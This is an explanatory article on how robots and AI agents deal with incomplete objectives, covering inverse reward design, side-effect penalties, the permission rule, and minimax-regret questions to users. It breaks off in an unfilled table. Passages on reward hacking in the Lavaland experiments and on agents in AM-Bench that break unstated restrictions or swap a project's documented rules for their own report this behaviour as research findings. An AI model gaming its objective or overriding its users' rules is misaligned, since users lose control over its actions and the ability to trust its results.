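# Asking Users Questions or Inferring Preferences from Specified Objectives: Tradeoffs for Robot Safety

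## Why a robot's instructions leave its user's wishes uncertain

A robot that works for a person needs a goal, but the person who supplies the goal almost never writes down everything that matters. Someone who tells a cleaning robot to do the floors also wants the cat to stay indoors and the vase to stay intact. AI safety researchers have proposed two main ways for the robot to deal with what the goal leaves out. It can estimate the person's other preferences from the goal, or it can ask the person before it acts. A wrong estimate can do damage, and questions take up time that the person hoped to save by having a robot. Much of the research concerns how to balance these drawbacks and whether the two methods work better together.

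Researchers in this field use "robot" broadly. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use it for any artificial agent, so the term covers a machine that pushes boxes, a simulated figure on a grid and a language model that books flights. The *user* is the person the robot acts for. Researchers tend to call that person the *designer* when they write the goal as a mathematical function.

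### States, policies and rewards

Most of the technical work describes the robot's situation as a *Markov decision process*, a model with a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model also includes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to states or to the actions taken in them, where higher is better. A *policy* specifies what the robot does in every possible state, or the probability of each action it might take there. Planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

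A state can contain many details, so *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes each state by the values of its *features*, such as the robot's location, the position of each box, whether a door is open and whether a carpet is clean. One switch, one carpet and three doors, each in one of two conditions, give 32 combinations for each robot location.

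A *side effect* is a change to a feature beyond what the goal calls for. Many side effects are harmless, such as the changes in a robot's position and battery level when it crosses a room. The robot may also leave a door open, which speeds up its work but lets the cat out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines *negative side effects* as undesired effects that the robot's model of the world leaves out. Software agents also have side effects, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files among them.

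The *specified objective* is the goal or reward function that the user gives the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the proxy reward. The *true reward* is the function that would score outcomes as the user really values them, and the robot cannot observe it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, both are weighted sums. Each function multiplies the amount of each feature that a course of action brings about by a weight, then adds up the results. Leaving a feature out of the specified objective therefore gives it a weight of zero. The robot cannot tell from that zero whether the user decided that dirt on the carpet does not matter or never thought about the carpet.

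### Why people leave things out

The most obvious reason is that complete instructions take effort. Zhang and colleagues observe that a user often lacks the time, patience, or foresight to cover every feature that might matter.

Even professionals do not foresee everything a robot will encounter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the hypothetical example of Alice, an engineer who expects her robot to travel over grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward function that sends it quickly to its target and keeps it off the grass where possible. Then the robot comes to a stretch of lava. Alice never considered lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe how such gaps ordinarily arise. Designers make sure that a system's model covers what its assigned task requires, but they overlook details of the surroundings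 that are unrelated to the task. Designers may also come from a different culture than the system's users, and so miss things that those users would find obvious.

Other omissions are deliberate. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) points out that users may purposely leave out details that they think are irrelevant or that the robot must already know, and may be wrong on both counts. This usually works between people, since a human housekeeper does know about cats and vases. Some preferences are so basic that no one would think to state them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls these "background desiderata". Its example is a programmer who wants help with some code and assumes the help will be in the same programming language. The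 programmer might not mention this even if asked to describe the final goal in full.

Users may not credit machines with as much common sense as the older papers assume. Participants in the study *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) felt that current AI needs much more detailed and prescriptive instructions than a human colleague, because they did not trust it to infer unstated context. One of them specified a script-writing assistant down to the individual components of its interface, hoping to leave it little room to deviate. Misplaced trust therefore cannot explain every gap in users' instructions.

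Long instructions have gaps too, because no usable description covers everything. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with requests for AI-generated images in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. A request that settled every object, shadow and texture might have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves. Good requests leave a lot implicit, and people go wrong when they leave the wrong things implicit. The wood of the table hardly matters in a picture of a family at breakfast, unless the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. On this view, an incomplete objective is a normal result of sensible communication, and more careful users would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

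Tests of language-model agents illustrate what can happen when instructions leave out a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and prepared each in one complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. The researchers ran five models through four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's context and tools. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. One incomplete version left out the restrictions, but the researchers still scored the agents against them. In that version, the agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 4.7%, and no run did both.

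Huang and colleagues made these omissions on purpose and placed forbidden tools within the agents' reach, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often real users forget a restriction. The figures do show that an agent can complete its task at the usual rate while breaking a rule it was never given in nearly every run. A user who checks only whether the job got done would not notice.

### The switch and the carpet

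Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest path crosses a carpet, which the robot would dirty. On other paths, the robot would have to move boxes that might hold something fragile, or open a door that the user may want shut. The robot has a full map and can predict the effect of each movement, but unlike the user, it doesn't know what is in the boxes or whether the carpet matters.

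A smaller version with illustrative numbers lets us compare the robot's options. Suppose there are only two routes, and leaving the switch on is worth 0. The carpet route is worth 10 if the user does not mind a dirty carpet and −40 if the user does. The detour takes longer but changes nothing that the user might care about, so it is worth 4 in both cases. Asking the user a question subtracts 1, whatever the answer. Before asking anything, the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 that the user minds.

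| | User does not mind (probability 0.7) | User minds (probability 0.3) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet route | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The expected value of the carpet route is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5. A robot that cannot ask should therefore take the detour, and even leaving the switch on would be better than crossing the carpet. There is a 70% chance that the user does not mind and the carpet route is best, but the loss if the user does mind is large enough to outweigh the likely gain.

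If *p* is the probability that the user minds dirt on the carpet, the carpet route has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*. This exceeds the detour's 4 only when *p* is below 0.12, so the robot must be more than 88% confident that dirt is acceptable for the short route to be the better choice. The threshold is this high because crossing the carpet gains 6 over the detour if the user doesn't mind but loses 44 if the user does.

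The threshold depends heavily on how bad the damage is. If a dirty carpet made the short route worth −10 instead of −40, the threshold would rise to 0.3, which is the robot's prior, and the two routes would be equally good. Making the detour worse matters less. If it took so long that it was worth only 1, the threshold would rise to 0.18, and the detour would still be the better choice at the robot's prior. Saisubramanian and colleagues, who use a similar example with a box and a rug, suggest that a user may well tolerate some dirt if avoiding the rug makes the job take ten times as long. They also note that time and the cost of cleaning are measured in different units. The carpet example puts both on one scale, which a real robot could not do without knowing something about its user.

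The specified objective rewards a quick trip to the switch and has no entry for the carpet. It gives the carpet route a score of 10 and the detour a score of 4. The true reward is either the same function or that function with a penalty of 50 for a dirty carpet, and the robot has to act without being certain which. The robot also needs a source for its prior of 0.3. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a probability for each feature in doubt. One point researchers disagree about is whether the robot could get a better prior by studying the objective it received.

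### What the robot can do

The crudest response is to maximise the specified objective literally. The robot then crosses the carpet and does 9 points worse on average than if it had taken the detour. OpenAI gives a similar example from software, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

A second possibility is for the robot to treat the specified objective as evidence about the true reward and estimate how probable various true rewards are. This is the idea behind *inverse reward design*. In the carpet example, a successful estimate would change the 0.3, but the robot would choose differently only if that figure fell below 0.12.

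The robot can also act cautiously without learning anything more about the user. Some methods change the robot's incentives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), for example, proposes adding a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Another method is the *permission rule*, under which the robot never changes a feature unless it knows that the user allows it. A robot following this rule takes the detour, which is also the better choice at a prior of 0.3. Caution works less well in a building where every route involves changing a feature that the robot doesn't know it may change. There, the robot can be sure of breaking nothing only by staying where it is. Zhang and colleagues exclude that policy from their solutions because, although safe, it accomplishes nothing.

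Finally, the robot can ask, take the penalty of 1, and choose its route after hearing the answer. Whether asking is worth the penalty depends on how likely the answer is to change the robot's choice and how much better the new route would be.

Developers of language-model agents currently want them both to infer what users want and to ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In its fuller specification, OpenAI tells the assistant to lean towards caution when the user's goals are unclear and to limit irreversible harm. OpenAI also favours checking with the user before consequential steps when an instruction looks mistaken, though it considers confirming every step impractical. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they say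 unnecessary questions on simple tasks make it annoying and less useful. None of this guidance specifies how likely the user must be to object before a robot should stop and ask.

Researchers who favour estimating the user's wishes argue that the robot often doesn't need to ask, because the specified objective contains much of the evidence about what the user wants when it is read in light of the situation its designer had in mind. Those who favour asking argue that a gap in the objective doesn't give the robot permission to change anything, and that only the user can give that permission.

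## The case for estimating preferences from the specified objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot treat its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of success, as a conventional planner does. How much the robot can infer from this observation depends on the setting the designer wrote the function for. In their example, an engineer named Alice wrote a reward function for maps of lawns and dirt paths. On those maps, the robot would have driven the same way whether the function ignored lava or heavily penalised it, so Alice had no occasion to choose between the two. A robot given information about which maps she had in mind can infer that her function is informative about grass but not about lava.

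People interpret ordinary speech similarly. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as the equivalent for rewards. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". The robot could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have asked for that.

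### Inverse reward design

Reward design is the designer's problem of choosing an objective that will make the robot behave well. In *inverse reward design* (IRD), the robot solves the reverse problem. It uses the specified objective, a model of the *training environment* the designer wrote that objective for, and a set of candidate true rewards to compute how probable each candidate is.

The method depends on an assumption about designers: they are more likely to write an objective the better the robot would behave under it in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. For a specified objective *s* and a true reward *t*, the designer's probability of writing *s* is

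P(*s* | *t*) = exp(β × V(*s*, *t*)) / Z(*t*)

V(*s*, *t*) is the expected total of the true reward *t* when the robot pursues *s* in the training environment. The function exp raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Z(*t*) is a normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × V(*s′*, *t*)) over every objective *s′* that the designer could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

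P(*t* | *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *t*) × P(*t*)

Here P(*t*) is the robot's prior probability for the true reward, P(*t* | *s*) is its posterior probability after seeing the objective, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The parameter β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing objectives. If β is 0, the robot assumes the designer picks at random, so it learns nothing from the choice. As β grows, the designer becomes more likely to pick the objective that works best in the training environment. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

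### The carpet example

Suppose the user who sends the robot to the switch could have written either of two objectives. One rewards speed and leaves out the carpet, and the other also subtracts 50 for dirtying it. The robot receives the first. Its prior probability that the user minds a dirty carpet is 0.3, as before, and it assumes a β of 0.1.

If the house where the user tested the objective had no carpet, both objectives would have sent the robot along the same route. A user who minds would then have been just as likely to make the omission as a user who doesn't, so the probability that the user minds stays at 0.3 and the robot takes the detour.

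Suppose the test house had a carpet on the short route. The robot would have crossed the carpet if its objective had no penalty and gone around it if its objective included one.

| | Worth if the objective omits the carpet | Worth if the objective penalises dirt | Probability that the user omits the carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| User does not mind | 10 | 4 | *e*^1 / (*e*^1 + *e*^0.4) ≈ 0.646 |
| User minds | −40 | 4 | *e*^−4 / (*e*^−4 + *e*^0.4) ≈ 0.012 |

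A user who minds would have had to watch the robot dirty the carpet in the test house and leave the objective as it was. The model gives that a probability of only about 1.2%. The posterior probability that the user minds is

0.3 × 0.0121 / (0.3 × 0.0121 + 0.7 × 0.646) ≈ 0.008

This is far below the threshold of 0.12, so the robot crosses the carpet, with an expected worth of 10 − 50 × 0.008 = 9.6. The objective, the prior and the true preferences are the same in both cases, and only the robot's knowledge of the test house differs.

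The result also depends on β. With a β of 0.01, the same omission lowers the probability only to about 0.25, and the robot still takes the detour. It switches to the carpet once β exceeds roughly 0.035. The robot's builders have to assume a value for β because they can't determine it from the objective. Real designers may also make mistakes that this model does not describe at any value of β.

### The normalising constant

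With two possible objectives, Z(*t*) has two terms. When the weights can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many possible objectives and the sum becomes an integral. For each term, the robot also has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would have behaved under that objective. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable because the posterior has one normalising constant and the likelihood inside it has another, which changes with each candidate reward.

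The robot must keep Z(*t*), which compares the chosen objective with the alternatives under the same true reward. Without this comparison, a candidate reward that gave high scores to every possible behaviour would look probable just because its scores were high.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the first, the robot draws a finite sample of objectives, plans with each of them, and uses the results in place of the full integral. They find that adding the candidate true reward to the sample helps.

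The second approximation replaces the integral over objectives with an integral over *trajectories*, the courses of action available in the training environment. This turns the problem into *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older technique that infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the specified objective, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot trusts the designer more.

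### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid where a robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test map, 5% of the cells were lava, and the rest were dirt and grass in the same proportions. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared IRD robots using each approximation with a robot that maximised the specified objective literally.

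In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. Because the training map had no lava, any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training, so IRD leaves that weight uncertain.

Another condition modelled *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on its objective in a way the designer did not intend. A standard example is a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again. The robot in this condition had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. At test time, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A literal robot might head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. An IRD robot infers that an objective based on either sensor would have done equally well in training, so it goes to a target that both sensors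 identify.

The harder conditions removed the terrain indicators. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose average and spread depended on the terrain, and it had no lava detector. The simulated designer wanted to assign values of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, the designer used 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to fit a linear function from the raw numbers to these values. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, then assigned each label its value.

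IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both of the simpler conditions. They did about as well with raw observations, which is more impressive because neither the robot nor its designer had a label for lava. The classifier made the task much harder for all the robots. It must assign every lava cell to one of its three terrain classes, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one cell as the target. The inference is also harder because IRD looks for a linear reward that would explain the robot's behaviour in training, but the robot planned that behaviour using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw observations. IRD must find a good fit and estimate its uncertainty at the same time.

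No human designers took part in the Lavaland experiments. The researchers drew the objectives at random in the simpler conditions and built them from fixed values in the harder ones, so the experiments test the inference on designers who behave much as the model assumes.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to decide how to act on its posterior. In the carpet example it maximises expected worth, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the average of the candidate rewards, which ignores the uncertainty. If the candidate values for lava are spread evenly above and below zero, they average to zero, and the robot crosses lava as readily as neutral ground.

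Their robot plans for the worst case instead. It samples rewards from the posterior, scores each path by the sampled reward that rates it lowest, and takes the path with the highest score. The researchers also tried choosing the worst reward separately at every step, which is more cautious and was considerably more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because the step-by-step version needs only one pessimistic sample for each type of terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every type at once.

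Worst-case planning guards against the worst reward in the sample, however improbable it is. The robot's caution therefore depends on the sample size, which can look like a computational detail. If the probability that the user minds dirt is 0.008, a sample of 20 rewards has about a 15% chance of including one that penalises dirt, while a sample of 300 has about a 91% chance.

The plan also depends on what the robot compares its options with. In the carpet example, the worst case is −40 for the carpet route and 4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot instead measures every route relative to the carpet route, the carpet route scores 0 whether or not the user minds. The detour scores −6 if the user doesn't mind and 44 if the user does. The detour's worst case is now −6, which is below 0, so the robot crosses the carpet even though the user's preferences have not changed.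 A robot that maximised expected worth would choose the same route under either comparison.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The first sets the value of the starting state to zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot falls back on what it would have done there. The third compares each path with all the other paths available under the same reward. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

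Even with a sensible reference point, this kind of caution can make a robot miss good outcomes. Unfamiliar terrain could be very bad or very good, but a worst-case planner always assumes it is bad, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that overcoming it will require follow-up questions to the designer.

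### Advantages over asking

The Lavaland robot never contacts Alice. Its caution comes from a function she has already written and the maps she wrote it for, so she does no extra work. This matters most when nobody is available to answer questions. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) barred agents from asking questions during tests because automated assistants and background tasks often run where interruptions are unwelcome.

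Even when a user is available, asking them may add little. When the test house had a carpet, the robot's probability of 0.008 gave the carpet route an expected value of 9.6. No route is worth more than 10, so an answer could add at most 0.4, which is less than the 1 deducted for asking.

The robot may also be unable to express its uncertainty as a question. When the terrain was hidden, it had no indicator for lava, so it could not have asked whether Alice minded it driving over some. It could still tell that her reward was unreliable on that terrain. Designers also cannot answer questions about things they do not know, a problem that comes up again with software agents.

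### One objective for each environment

If one written reward is evidence of what the designer wants, several should be better evidence. Designers usually tune a single reward to work in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often worsens it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment. The robot multiplies its prior by one IRD likelihood for each reward, then plans with the mean reward under the resulting posterior.

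This helps the robot tell which omissions are informative. If a user writes objectives for four houses without carpets, the probability that the user minds the robot crossing carpets stays at 0.3. If the user then writes a fifth objective for a house with a carpet on the short route, and that objective doesn't mention the carpet either, the probability falls to 0.008.

Ratner and colleagues tested the approach on people. Thirty participants used sliders to set the weights for five grid maps. Another 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. On average, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time than designing one reward for all the environments. The study also measured *regret*, which is how far the robot falls short of the best achievable true reward. Designing the rewards separately reduced regret by 69.8%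 in new environments.

In the grid maps, applying IRD to the single reward also lowered regret, though by less than separate design did. This is better evidence for IRD than Lavaland because people set the weights. However, the researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to reproduce it. Participants didn't have to remember what mattered, so the study doesn't show how well IRD works when a designer forgets the carpet.

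The advantage was largest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant terrains. With two terrains per map, the trade-offs were easy to get right under either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. Separate design also saved a significant amount of time when there were five maps, but not when there were three, seven or nine.

### Preferences in the state of the world

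Jeon and colleagues extend this reasoning beyond written rewards. They treat many kinds of behaviour as choices among options, and assume that the better an option's outcome is under the true reward, the more likely a person is to choose it. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, has chosen that over letting it continue. If pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods.

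The state of a room when a robot arrives already provides some evidence of what its owner wants. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) suggests that people forget to mention things that should stay the same because they are used to having them that way. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that its owner has been careful around it, because it would probably have broken by now if the owner had not cared.

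*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot assumes that a person, again called Alice, has been acting in the room for some number of steps. For a given set of reward weights, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as it now looks, adding up the probabilities of all the paths she might have taken. It adjusts the weights to make the present state as probable as possible. It then adds the inferred reward to the specified one, with a parameter that sets the balance between them.

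The researchers compared RLSP with three other robots in small grid worlds. One followed the specified reward literally, one was penalized for any change to the features it first observed, and one was penalized for making states harder to reach.

| Test | Literal | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
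| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples with no stated goal | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train running with a spare battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. The battery test shows that inference can offer more than general caution. Alice had already used one battery, and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that she wanted it to keep running, and put in the spare battery without being told to. Both penalty methods penalized using the battery as a side effect.

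RLSP failed with the distant vase because Alice had no reason to go near it, so its survival was not evidence that she cared about it. The robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, since some of the possible starting points would have taken her past it.

RLSP also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been active. If the estimate is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone but becomes worse at guessing what she wants done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she barely cares about apples. More fundamentally, the inferred reward tends to favour keeping things as they are, while a user who gives a robot a task usually wants something changed. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that a robot would not infer from a messy room that Alice wants it tidied.

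Jeon and colleagues apply this to carpets. If people can reach a place by a paved path or over a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, they have probably avoided it on purpose. Suppose that a spotless carpet on the short route is nine times as likely in the home of a user who minds dirt as in the home of one who doesn't. Seeing one would raise the robot's probability that its user minds dirt from 0.3 to about 0.79.

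Combining this with IRD takes some care. If users leave the carpet out of the objective because it is always clean, the omission and the clean carpet are not independent. In that case, a robot that multiplies the two likelihoods will treat the omission as stronger evidence than it is.

### Language models and unstated preferences

IRD and RLSP both need a list of features and a prior over rewards, which researchers have supplied by hand for small simulated worlds. Language models are another source, because they have learned from human writing that, for example, people generally do not like water on their laptops. They can apply this knowledge without calculating how likely a designer was to write a particular objective. In the carpet example, a language model could suggest that the carpet is worth considering and give a rough prior for whether the user minds.

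*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to add "common sense" constraints to a robot arm's movements. For example, the arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of written safety rules and a small model trained to select the ones that apply to the task and scene. A planner then proposes a series of actions, and a second model checks the plan. If the plan fails, the second model revises the list of rules and the planner tries again. The robot acts only on a plan that passes, and calls for human help after three failures.

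The small model in this system learns from examples that people have labeled with the rules that apply, so it learns what is generally considered safe. This is well suited to rules about water and electronics, but less suited to preferences on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a faster trip is worth a dirty carpet.

*GIFT* (2026) adds task-specific evidence by using a language model to infer the intent behind a person's demonstrations. The robot then applies what it has learned about rewards to new objects that play the same role. In tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, this worked better than comparing objects by appearance or description. The system cannot yet estimate how reliable the inferred intent is, or decline to act when it is unsure. IRD's posterior was designed to provide this kind of uncertainty estimate.

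Software agents can look for evidence in the user's files and records. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same principle as IRD to instructions in plain language. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that payments had usually gone through despite the timeouts, so an agent that follows the request literally will charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so the agent could find the problem by reading the logs but not by asking the user.

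Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, but not the other 48%.

They then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The user's instruction covered at most two of them. The researchers told the agents either to carry out the instruction literally or to treat it as evidence. In the second case, the agents could also question a simulated user. For the eight frontier models, treating the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points. The same models met all five requirements 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when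 the instruction stated all five.

In most of the failures the researchers examined, the agent had handled the available evidence badly. Agents commonly replaced a rule documented in the project with their own, or ran a check that displayed the problem and then never fixed it. These agents did better when they looked for unstated requirements, but they usually missed some.

Other tests show that agents gain from looking past the literal request. *AURA* (2026) uses questions that conceal what the user needs, such as asking where someone is to find out whether that person is available. An agent with a step for inferring intent scored 0.804 out of 1 for addressing the hidden need, compared with 0.223 for literal reading. A similar agent without the step scored 0.733, so most of the improvement did not depend on that step.

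Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave 16 models a harder test, made up of 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a user might ask the model to delete old documents but not want to lose files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, so this figure understates how well models would do on ordinary requests. When models met only some of the requirements, they had often acted without first checking things like the user's calendar or accessibility settings.

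Restrictions on what the agent may do are probably the riskiest thing to leave to inference, because an agent can break them and still finish the job. Huang and colleagues advise users to state these restrictions before handing over a task, including which data the agent may access and which changes need approval. They warn against relying on the agent to infer them from the goal. They base this advice on the failures they observed and have not tested whether it helps.

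## The case for asking before acting

In the carpet example, when the test house had a carpet on the short route, the robot put the probability that its user minded dirt at 0.008 and drove across. Zhang and colleagues would have it ask first, because they think a robot that people can trust changes something only if the user has explicitly allowed the change, however likely the user is to agree. The robot can use an estimate to decide what to ask about, but it still needs the user's answer.

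The navigation example shows the problem with relying on the objective. A robot told to turn off a switch cannot infer from that instruction whether the boxes hold glass.

Asking first has a lower average value than acting at once when the robot's estimate is right. At a probability of 0.008, crossing the carpet at once is worth 9.6 on average, while asking first is worth about 8.95 after deducting 1 for the question. But a robot that asks no longer depends on an assumed value of β, or on the user having watched it cross the carpet in the test house. If the user was out of the room at the time, 0.008 is far too low, and the robot will find out only by asking.

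### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot sorts the features of its world into three groups. *Free* features are those it knows it may change, such as its own location and the switch. *Locked* features are those it knows it must never change, such as a vase the user has warned it about. The rest are *unknown*. The user knows which changes are acceptable, so for the user every feature is either free or locked. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot's lists of free and locked features may be incomplete but contain no errors.

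Under the permission rule, the robot treats unknown features as locked. The user's answer to a question reclassifies a feature as free or locked. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the robot asks whether it may move box 1 or box 2, and the user allows only box 1, so box 1 becomes free and box 2 becomes locked.

A *safely-optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected reward among those that never change a locked or unknown feature. In the carpet example, this is the detour, with a reward of 4, until the user allows the carpet to get dirty, and then the carpet route, with a reward of 10.

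The robot finds this policy with a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear. Its variables are the numbers x(*s*, *a*), each of which is the expected number of times the robot will take action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted by a factor γ for each step. The robot solves

maximise Σ x(*s*, *a*) × r(*s*, *a*), summed over all states and actions

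subject to two constraints:

Σ x(*s′*, *a′*) = γ × Σ x(*s*, *a*) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) + δ(*s′*), for every state *s′*

x(*s*, *a*) = 0, for every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature has changed

The first line is the total reward *r* that the robot expects to collect. The first constraint keeps the visits consistent with how the world works. Its left side counts visits to a state, and its right side counts arrivals from other states, plus 1 if the robot starts there (δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others). The second constraint is the permission rule. It allows no visits to states with a dirty carpet, which excludes any policy that would dirty the carpet. The solution gives the robot's policy, since the probability of taking an action in a state is the share of visits to that state in which the robot takes that action.

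The rule is a constraint, not a penalty in the reward, so no gain in speed can outweigh it. It also applies to temporary changes, so a robot that opens an unknown door and closes it behind itself still breaks the rule, because it has visited a state in which the door was open.

### Which features are worth asking about

A robot that asked about every unknown feature would be safe but, as Zhang and colleagues put it, "unbearably tedious". They first discard questions whose answers couldn't affect what the robot does.

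In the navigation example, the robot's fastest route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best route moves box b1 and opens door d2. If b1 is also locked, the robot moves b2 and opens d2, and if both boxes are locked, it walks around them and opens d2. These four routes are the *dominating policies*, meaning each is the best available for some combination of locked and free features. The carpet, b1, b2 and d2 are *relevant* because at least one dominating policy changes each of them. A third box, b3, and a third door, d3, are irrelevant because the best route never changes them, whatever the user allows, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

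The obvious way to find the dominating policies is to solve the linear program once for every combination of locked features. With six unknown features, that means 64 times. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, builds up the list from the routes themselves:

1. It assumes that all the unknown features are free and finds the best route, which crosses the carpet. The carpet goes on the list of relevant features.
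2. It locks the carpet and solves again. The new route changes b1 and d2, so both go on the list.
3. It goes on locking combinations of listed features until no new feature turns up and it has dealt with every combination.

The algorithm also skips combinations whose result it can predict. If the best route with the carpet locked doesn't move b2, locking b2 as well doesn't change that route. In this example, the four relevant features have 16 combinations and the algorithm skips 11 of them, so it solves the program five times. Zhang and colleagues prove that it finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, though, the work doubles with each additional relevant feature.

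Regan and Boutilier had the same problem with a related set of policies. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they report that these policies can speed up planning under an uncertain reward, but that there are usually too many of them for this to help much. They therefore add and remove policies as the user answers questions.

### Choosing one question

Suppose the robot already has a safe route and may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* features. It should ask about the features where the user's answers could improve its route the most, but it can't know the answers in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore use *minimax regret*, in which the robot calculates the most it could lose by asking each possible question instead of a better one, then picks the question for which that loss is smallest.

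Let *C* be the set of features that the user would allow the robot to change, and u(*q*, *C*) the worth of the robot's best safe route after it asks about the features in *q*. The robot can use a feature in *C* only if it asked about it. The maximum regret of a question is then

MR(*q*) = max over *q′* and *C* of [u(*q′*, *C*) − u(*q*, *C*)]

where *q′* is any other question of the same size. The formula contains no probabilities, so the robot needs no estimate of what the user is likely to say.

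Suppose, for illustration, that the carpet route is worth 10, the route past b1 9, the route past b2 8 and the route around the boxes 6. A detour that changes nothing is worth 4. The robot may ask about two features.

| Question | Worst case for this question | Best route another question would have opened | Route the robot takes | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
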